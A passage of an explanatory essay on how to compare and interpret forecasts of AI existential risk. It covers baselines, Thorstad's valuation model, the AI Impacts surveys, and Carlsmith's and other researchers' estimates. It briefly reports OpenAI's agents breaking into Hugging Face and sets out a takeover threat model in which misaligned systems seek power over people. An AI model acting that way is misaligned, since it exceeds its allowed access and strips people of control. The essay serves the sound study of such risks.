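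The discussion also included a calculation of how such differences should affect people's work. Suppose one person puts the overall chance of takeover at 60% and another at 1%, and they agree about how tractable each kind of work is. The first should value work on preventing takeover 60 times as highly as the second does. Other work on the long-term future has value only if there is no takeover, so the first should value it 40/99, or about 0.4, times as highly. Both comparisons should use the all-things-considered probability, because work on takeover can remove only the risk that other people's efforts leave, and the value of other work depends on whether takeover actually happens. Using a business-as-usual probability of 60% in the second comparison would understate the value of that other work.

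### What a reduction in risk is worth

To decide how much to spend on reducing a risk this century, people also have to assume something about the centuries after it. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad showed how much this assumption matters. He argues that, across a range of assumptions, the belief that existential risk is very high undermines the belief that reducing it is astronomically valuable. Many people hold both beliefs, and the first seems to support the second.

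He starts from a simple model, which he credited to Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), an earlier version of the paper. Every century that humanity survives has the same value, v. Every century carries the same risk of extinction, r, and nothing after extinction has any value. Humanity has a chance of 1 − r of surviving this century, (1 − r)² of surviving the next one too, and so on, so the expected value of the future is

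v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

The future is worth only four centuries if the risk is 20% per century, but nearly a thousand if it is 0.1%.

Now suppose a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and does nothing about later ones. Humanity's chance of getting through the century rises by f × r. If it does get through, it has this century's value and then faces the same prospects as before, which together are worth

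v + v(1 − r)/r = v/r.

Multiplying the extra chance of survival by what survival is worth gives the value of the project:

(f × r) × (v/r) = f × v.

The value of halving the risk doesn't depend on how high the risk is. Halving a 20% risk adds 10 percentage points to the chance of survival, and surviving is worth 5 centuries, so the project is worth half a century. Halving a 2% risk adds 1 point, but surviving is worth 50 centuries, so the project is still worth half a century.

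In this model, a project that removes a given fraction of the risk has the same value whether r is a business-as-usual or an all-things-considered probability. If the project instead removes a fixed number of percentage points, it is worth less when the risk is higher. Removing one percentage point is worth a twentieth of a century when the risk is 20% and half a century when it is 2%. Even a project that cut the risk by a tenth in every future century would be worth only five-ninths of a century if the risk started at 20%.

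These results come from assuming that a dangerous century is followed only by other dangerous centuries. Thorstad gives the example of someone with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts for a weekend, she should do a great deal to survive the weekend. If it lasts for a year, she will almost certainly die whatever she does today, and might do better to enjoy herself.

Many people who think the risk is high believe that humanity is in something more like the weekend. They expect a short "time of perils", after which people will have learned to manage dangerous technology. Suppose the risk is 20% in this century and the next, and 0.1% per century from then on. Once humanity is safe, its future is worth 999 centuries. Surviving the present century brings one century's value and an 80% chance of a further 1,000 centuries' worth, or 801 in all. A project that cuts this century's risk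 by a tenth adds 2 percentage points to the chance of survival, so it is worth

2% × 801 ≈ 16 centuries,

instead of the tenth of a century that it was worth under constant risk. (One sentence in Thorstad's draft gives 160, but his formula and table both give 16.) His table shows how quickly this falls if the danger lasts longer or the later risk is higher.

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
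|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.1 |

The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper describes the time of perils as less than 50 centuries of high risk followed by a risk below 1% per century. These limits are generous, since at either one, with 20% risk per century during the high-risk period, the project is worth less than two centuries.

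The low risk in later centuries is also an expected response, though a very distant one. Using Ord's 1 in 6 for every future century assumes that humanity never gets better at handling the danger, which Ord does not believe. The level of risk this century matters again if the danger is short. Suppose it lasts only until 2100, and the risk is 0.1% per century afterwards. Surviving is then worth 1,000 centuries, so cutting the risk by a tenth is worth about 17 centuries if the risk is 1 in 6 and about 33 if it is 1 in 3. The all-things-considered figure is normally the better one to use, because a project works on the risk that remains after others have acted. Using the business-as-usual figure doubles the project's estimated value, an overstatement like the one the charity's director made.

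Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far so soon. Greater unity among nations would help, but some countries contain more than 5% of the world's people, so a united humanity would have at most about 20 times as much at stake as they do. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, richer societies spend more on safety, but the danger comes from consumption, whereas people who worry about AI think it comes from new technology. A colony on Mars would offer little protection from a superintelligence that had taken over the Earth.

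However, he leaves aside the possibility that matters most for AI, which is that advanced AI could end the time of perils by managing the other risks. In that case, this century's transition to superintelligence could be the main danger humanity ever faces, and surviving it would be enormously valuable. Otherwise, a civilisation that survives AI may later invent something just as dangerous.

The essay *Extinction risk and longtermism* offers other replies. It cites the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to give either a very high or a very low probability that humans survive for a billion years, partly because nobody knows what people will do to prepare. It also questions how high a constant risk would be. The economist Nicholas Stern used 0.1% per year, or about 9.5% per century, but the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought this was at least ten times too high. At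 a tenth of Stern's rate, the risk is about 1% per century, and in the simple model each percentage point of risk removed is worth nearly ten times as much.

Thorstad's result is about how much a reduction in existential risk is worth, not how to achieve one, though the title of Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023) could suggest that optimism makes people safer. He also accepts that some measures may be worth their cost for the benefit of people alive today alone. For those people, the size of the reduction in percentage points matters directly. Halving a 20% risk of extinction in their lifetimes lowers each person's chance of being killed by 10 percentage points, while halving a 2% risk lowers it by 1.

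## Judging whether risk has risen or fallen

People who fund work on AI risk, or pass laws about it, eventually want to know whether the risk is going down. The obvious way to find out is to compare an old estimate with a new one:

1. Check that both figures are for the same outcome.
2. Check that they have the same end date. "By 2100" always ends in the same place, but "within ten years" ended in 2033 for someone speaking in 2023 and ends in 2036 for someone speaking in 2026.
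3. Check that the same people gave both figures, and that they adjusted for other people's opinions both times or neither time.
4. Check that both figures use the same baseline.
5. If they pass, split the change into its causes.

Two forecasts can show whether risk has changed only if they cover the same kind of event. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, based on a survey from May and June 2026, the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that by the end of 2050 AI causes an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The superforecasters' figure of 0.88% that Liam used in his calculation also ran to 2050, but it was for a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity. The gap between the two figures therefore doesn't show that superforecasters became 80 times as worried.

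An example with invented numbers shows what the baseline check catches. A forecaster estimates the risk of an AI takeover by 2100 twice, three years apart. Both times, "response" means the same large international effort, which we assume would reveal nothing about how dangerous the technology is.

| | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without a response | 30% | 40% |
| Risk with a response | 10% | 10% |
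| Chance of a response | 50% | 75% |
| All-things-considered probability | 20% | 17.5% |

The last row comes from the usual weighted sum:

2023: 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 10% = 20%.
2026: 0.25 × 40% + 0.75 × 10% = 17.5%.

Her business-as-usual probability rose by 10 percentage points, while her all-things-considered probability fell by 2.5. She thinks AI is more dangerous than she used to believe, and that people are more likely to do something about it.

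A journalist who finds the 20% in an old interview and the 40% in a new one could report that her estimate has doubled. Another who finds the 30% and the 17.5% could report that it has nearly halved. Both would be quoting real numbers, but they would be comparing a business-as-usual probability with an all-things-considered one, and neither of those probabilities has doubled or nearly halved.

### Splitting the change

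To find out why her overall figure fell, she can start from the 2023 numbers and update one at a time. If she first raises the risk without a response to 40%, the total rises from 20% to 25%. If she then raises the chance of a response to 75%, the total falls to 17.5%. The likelier response therefore removed 7.5 points, more than the 5 points added by the worse news about the technology.

She would get a different split by updating the chance of a response first.

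| Order | Worse news | Likelier response | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| News first | +5 | −7.5 | −2.5 |
| Response first | +2.5 | −5 | −2.5 |

The split depends on the order because a response removes more risk when there is more to remove, and bad news about a world without a response matters less once such a world is unlikely. Neither order is the correct one, so she can give both splits or average them, as with the two overlapping safeguards. The averages are +3.75 for the bad news and −6.25 for the response. If she publishes only one split, she should say which order she used.

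The two causes may also come from the same event. Suppose an accident in 2025 showed her that AI is more dangerous than she had thought and also frightened governments into negotiating. The accident then lowered her estimate by 2.5 points overall, and listing it only as bad news that raised the estimate by 5 points would be misleading.

A forecaster's estimate can change for reasons unrelated to any change in the world. Liam's peer-adjusted estimate rose about fivefold in a year, mainly because he changed how he weighted other people's opinions. A forecaster who finds a mistake in her old reasoning should correct the old estimate before comparing it with the new one.

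### Fixed and rolling baselines

A business-as-usual figure can also change because its starting date has moved. A fixed baseline assumes no change after a set date, so every later measure counts as a departure from it. A rolling baseline restarts at each new estimate and includes the measures already taken by then.

Suppose that in 2023 a legislature is considering a law on safety testing. A forecaster thinks the risk is 30% without the law and 22% with it, and gives the law an 80% chance of passing by 2026. No other response is possible, and she learns nothing new about the technology in the meantime.

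| | 2023 | 2026, if the law passed | 2026, if the law failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline, set in 2023 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Rolling baseline | 30% | 22% | 30% |
| All-things-considered probability | 23.6% | 22% | 30% |

The law lowers the rolling figure by 8 points and does not change the fixed one. The fixed figure is the risk if nobody had done anything more after 2023, so it changes only when the forecaster learns something about the danger itself. The law's effect is the 8-point gap between the fixed and rolling figures in 2026, so it would be a mistake to quote the two 30% figures as proof that the law achieved nothing.

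UNEP's projection of warming under current policies has a rolling baseline, because each year's edition includes the laws countries have passed since the last one. This kind of baseline is more useful for deciding what to do next. But when the projection falls, readers can't tell from the figure alone whether the cause was new laws or evidence that the hazard is smaller than previously thought.

A fixed baseline separates the two, but it becomes harder to use every year. Someone estimating the risk in 2026 from a 2023 baseline has to imagine three years without any of the later laws, pauses or testing institutes, and guess how companies would have behaved. By 2036 she would have to do this for thirteen years. A reasonable compromise is to estimate the risk from both the old and new baselines whenever the date moves, as UNEP did for its 1.5°C pathway, and to drop the old one when nobody can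 picture it any more.

### Why expected progress doesn't lower a forecast

In the example, passing the law removes 8 points of risk but lowers the all-things-considered probability by only 1.6, from 23.6% to 22%. The forecaster thought the law would probably pass, so she had already counted four-fifths of its benefit. If it fails, her estimate rises by 6.4 points. Weighting the two possible changes by their chances gives

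0.8 × (−1.6) + 0.2 × 6.4 = 0.

The law of total probability applies to news as well as to responses, so her probability today must equal the average of the estimates she might hold next year, weighted by how likely she is to hold each one. If she expected her estimate to be lower on average next year, she would have a reason to lower it today. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

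An all-things-considered probability already accounts for the safety work people expect, so only surprises can change it. If safety researchers work hard for three years and their all-things-considered probabilities stay the same, the work may still have been useful. It may have gone exactly as they expected, and without it the probabilities would have risen.

The same rule applies to growing worry. In a 2023 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith described a pattern in which many people who weren't worried about misaligned AI become much more worried after trying a new, better model such as GPT-4. He thought this could make sense if they hadn't expected AI to improve so quickly, or if they had other unexpected evidence, such as experts quitting their jobs. But someone who fully expected a model that good should have been that worried before it came out.

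The rule also limits how likely large increases can be. Suppose someone's probability is 5% and she thinks there is a chance q that it will one day reach 10%. Her probability today must be at least q × 10%, so q can't be more than a half. By the same reasoning, her chance of ever reaching 50% can't be more than 1 in 10. Someone whose probability is 1% contradicts herself if she says it will probably be 10% in a few years.

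An estimate can be more likely to fall than to rise even when its average change is zero. In the example, the estimate has an 80% chance of falling slightly and a 20% chance of rising a lot, so a forecaster who follows several such laws could see it drop many times in a row without having made a mistake. A commenter on the forum post *Somewhat against “just update all the way”* allowed that a steady trend in one direction could be innocent if new information happened to keep pointing the same way, or if the right answer depended on how much time had passed.

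The passage of time matters a great deal for forecasts of catastrophe. Suppose the risk of a takeover by 2100 is 20%, and 4 of those 20 points fall before 2030. If 2030 arrives without a takeover and without any other news, the remaining risk is

(20% − 4%) ÷ (100% − 4%) ≈ 16.7%.

The average across all futures is still 20%, because in 4% of them the takeover has happened and the probability is 100%. But people in the surviving futures will see their estimates fall even if nobody has made AI any safer. A forecaster can remove this effect by comparing her 2030 estimate with what she would have said in 2026 about the years from 2030 to 2100. A figure for "the next ten years" need not fall as time passes, because the period it covers moves forward and stays the same length.

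### What people did and what they learned

In his February 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord reviewed what had changed since he wrote his book. He distinguished two ways a risk can fall and illustrated each with an example from climate change.

The first is that people cut their emissions below business-as-usual levels. By then, emissions were heading somewhere between the lowest two of the four pathways climate researchers had originally used, well below RCP8.5.

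The second concerns climate sensitivity, which is how much the planet eventually warms if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubles. When Ord wrote the book, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change thought it was probably between 1.5°C and 4.5°C, which left about a 1 in 6 chance that it was higher. Much of the existential risk came from that possibility. The panel later narrowed the likely range to between 2.5°C and 4°C, and put the chance of a value below 5°C at 95%. Ord called this change "not causal, but evidential", because scientists had learned that the climate probably never was as sensitive as people feared.

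The reason the risk fell affects what to do next. If it fell because governments cut emissions, it could rise again if they stopped. If it fell because of a discovery about the climate, a change of government won't raise it again, although a later discovery might.

Ord also makes two comparisons about emissions that are easy to confuse. He compares the world with business as usual when he says that people's actions lowered the risk, but he compares his present forecast with his earlier one when he says that climate risk is down. The earlier forecast already included the response he expected, so emissions cuts would lower it only to the extent that they went better than expected. They could still have done so, because ruling out the worst emissions pathway removes many of the most dangerous futures.

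His discussion of Covid adds evidence about how people respond to danger. He had written that humanity would unite against a clear and present danger, but found that unity lasted only a few months before people divided along the usual political lines. Specialists had expected governments to panic about the next pandemic and then neglect it. He thought governments skipped the panic, because spending on biodefence was disappointing in Britain and worse in the United States. On the other hand, researchers produced several vaccines within a year, when the previous record was ten years.

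The weak spending makes a response to an engineered virus less likely, though the fast vaccines make any response more effective. Neither changes how dangerous the virus would be if nobody responded. Ord didn't apply the lesson about spending to AI, but it seems relevant, because one of his reasons for expecting a response to AI was that near misses would make people take the danger seriously.

For AI he described three large changes.

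| Change | Why it might lower the risk | Why it might raise the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Language models replaced game-playing agents as the leading systems | They are not agents unless people make them so, they have read a great deal about human values, and their abilities might level off near those of the people who wrote their training text | They need so much computing power that cautious laboratories came to depend on large companies that want products quickly |
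| Racing | None given | Microsoft and Google began to compete, which could push laboratories into riskier releases |
| Governance | Governments held a summit, 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration, and Britain and the United States set up safety institutes | None given |

He called the success of language models mixed, racing bad and governance good, and saw "no clear direction for the overall risk". Racing and governance are things people did, while the success of language models is closer to a discovery, since it showed which route to powerful AI works, though companies also chose to follow it.

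His estimate for AI therefore stayed near 1 in 10. The talk doesn't give a new business-as-usual figure, so nobody else can tell whether the business-as-usual risk and the chance of a response also stayed the same. As in the invented example, more racing could have raised the business-as-usual risk while better governance made a response more likely, and the two changes could have roughly cancelled out.

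Part of the good news has since weakened. Ord warned that people would probably turn language models into agents, and in September 2026 the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* described companies using agents to do market research, contact suppliers and negotiate contracts.

### The AI Impacts surveys

The longest series of comparable estimates comes from AI Impacts' survey of AI researchers. Katja Grace has led the survey four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to the organisation's *FAQ* on its methods. AI Impacts did not publish the 2024 results until September 2026.

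The 2023 and 2024 rounds both asked how likely it is that future advances in AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2023 results, and *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article from Portfolio, reports the 2024 results.

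| | October 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Median risk of extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 10% |
| Mean | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Year by which machines have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 | 2042 |
| Respondents who would be most optimistic if AI developed much more slowly | 5% | 9% |

The median researcher's estimate doubled from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose by only about 2 points, so the change was probably smaller than the doubling suggests. People tend to answer in round numbers, and if few choose anything between 5% and 10%, the median jumps from one to the other once more than half of them answer 10% or more. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. In 2024, the share was 51% for three versions of the question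 combined. A small number of people near the middle could have produced the whole doubling.

The respondents may also have been different people, because the survey doesn't follow a fixed group. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) went to authors from two major conferences, whereas the 2024 round covered researchers who had published at six leading conferences and journals in 2023. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, got replies from about 10%, and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. Portfolio reports that the survey team thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less at conferences and in journals like these. If company researchers are more or less worried than academics, the results could change as they drop out of the sample, even if nobody has changed their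 mind.

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes almost all of its questions as identical to those in the two earlier rounds. But the extinction question states no baseline, so its constant wording guarantees a constant baseline only if respondents kept reading it in the same way. Respondents who counted every response to the risk that they expected had become slightly more pessimistic overall. Those who assumed that efforts would stay as they were had a baseline that changed over time, and by December 2024 it included the new safety institutes in Britain and the United States. If these institutes help at all, the rise in this second group's figures slightly understates how much worse they thought the underlying danger had become.

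Faster progress may not explain the change, even though the expected date for machines that outdo people at everything came forward by five years. Researchers evidently don't raise their estimates of the danger every time they shorten their timelines. Between 2022 and 2023, that date had already come forward by twelve years, from 2059 to 2047, but the median answer to a related question about "extremely bad" outcomes stayed at 5%.

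The surveys are decent evidence that concern among published AI researchers rose modestly between late 2023 and late 2024. They can't show what happened afterwards, because the respondents answered long before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put an adapted version of the AI Impacts question to an audience at Harvard. Before the event, the audience's mean answer was 50.5%, about three times the 16.2% from the 2023 survey of AI researchers. The gap is almost no evidence about whether the risk has risen, because the people, the date and the baseline all changed at once. The paper notes that the audience members had chosen to attend, were not AI researchers answering a professional survey, picked from ranges instead of typing a number, and answered more than two years later. The question also had an added parenthesis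 with the word "unimpeded", which encourages people to imagine AI development without a response to its risks.

### Carlsmith's doubling

Comparing one person's answers to the same question at different times avoids most of these problems. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%. In May 2022 he added a note raising his estimate to above 10%.

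Both estimates come from the same person and cover the same outcome and end date, and losing one year out of about fifty hardly matters. The baseline also appears to be the same, because both figures are for the catastrophe actually happening by 2070, with no condition that efforts stay at some level. Both therefore probably include whatever responses he expected. This is a real rise in one person's all-things-considered probability, and a clearer one than any found in the surveys.

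Finding the cause is harder, because he gave no reasons in the note. His original estimate came from multiplying the probabilities of six premises:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that pursue goals.
2. People have strong incentives to build them.
3. Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
4. Some misaligned systems seek power over people in ways that matter a great deal.
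5. The problem grows until humanity as a whole has lost power.
6. Losing power in this way is an existential catastrophe.

A rise in the first probability would mean that he expected powerful AI sooner, while a rise in the third would mean that he thought alignment was harder. A rise in the fifth could mean that he expected a weaker response, with people less able to notice and correct failures. He might also have decided that his original numbers were too low for the evidence he already had, in which case his estimate rose without any change in the risk.

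Small increases in all six probabilities could have raised the estimate from 5% to more than 10%. If each had risen by an eighth of its value, for example from 64% to 72%, their product would have doubled. There may have been no single dramatic event in the intervening year.

The rise also doesn't show that he reasoned badly in 2021, unless he already thought then that a rise was more likely than not.

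### Claims from September 2026

Several AI researchers gave alarming figures in September 2026. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) compares three of these figures and points out that they rest on different assumptions. Reading them as a trend could therefore be misleading.

| Researcher | Risk of human extinction | End date | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | More than 10% | Within a decade | Not stated |
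| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | Not stated | Not stated |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70%, reportedly | Within three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown |

The figures come from three people answering three different questions, so the change from 10% to 70% isn't a change in anyone's estimate. Only Williams's figure, 70%, is clearly a business-as-usual probability. Someone who thinks a slowdown is likely could accept it and still have a much lower all-things-considered probability.

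Hubinger's figure also changed as journalists repeated it. The Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* quotes him as writing "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade", with no condition attached. In a summary above its article, the Los Angeles Times changed this to "this decade", which would move the end date about six years earlier. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, added "without proper safeguards", which turns a figure with no stated baseline into a business-as-usual one. If Hubinger gives a new estimate in 2029, a reader who compares it with the Los Angeles Times summary or Maxwell's version may mistake a difference in wording for a change in his view.

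NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that surveys of researchers suggest "growing concern". Its figures include Hinton's 10% chance that AI kills everyone, potentially within a decade, and a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years if people introduce no further safeguards. The two figures differ in outcome, end date and baseline, and the article gives no earlier figure for either that would show growth. Hinton's 10% is at the bottom of the 10 to 20% range he gave in 2024, although that range had no ten-year limit.

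The second figure comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which handled its baselines well. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 AI risks under two scenarios. They gave 18 of the risks a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 under business as usual, and 5 if people put pragmatic safeguards in place. A catastrophic outcome here means something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, far short of extinction.

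NDTV kept the condition but reported the 10% threshold as the estimate. NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030* gave the experts' figure for one of the risks, AI with dangerous capabilities, as 21.5%, but didn't say which scenario it belonged to. A reader of both articles might think the danger had doubled, even though both figures came from the same experts in the same study.

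Paul Christiano's statement that month is better evidence of a rise, because he described a change in his own view. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) reports that Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He gave no number or baseline, so it is unclear how large the change was or whether he had accounted for how people might respond to the risk.

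His end date also makes it unclear whether his estimate of the total risk changed or only its timing. Suppose someone's estimate of the risk by 2100 stays at 20%, but she comes to expect powerful AI sooner, so the part that falls before 2030 rises from 2 percentage points to 6. Expecting AI sooner could also raise her total, since people would have less time to prepare, but that is a separate judgement. Christiano's older figure of 46% doesn't show which changed, because it was for the ten years after people build AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, whenever that happens.

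Repeating the study with two scenarios could provide a much better comparison. If the same 272 experts answered the same questions in late 2027, and the organisers kept the baseline fixed at 2025, a change in the business-as-usual answers would show whether the experts thought the underlying danger had grown. The answers for a world with safeguards would show whether they had more or less confidence in the safeguards. To produce a forecast, the organisers would also have to add a question about how likely the safeguards are. If they kept 2030 as the end date, the answers would probably fall somewhat anyway, because two of the five years would already have passed.
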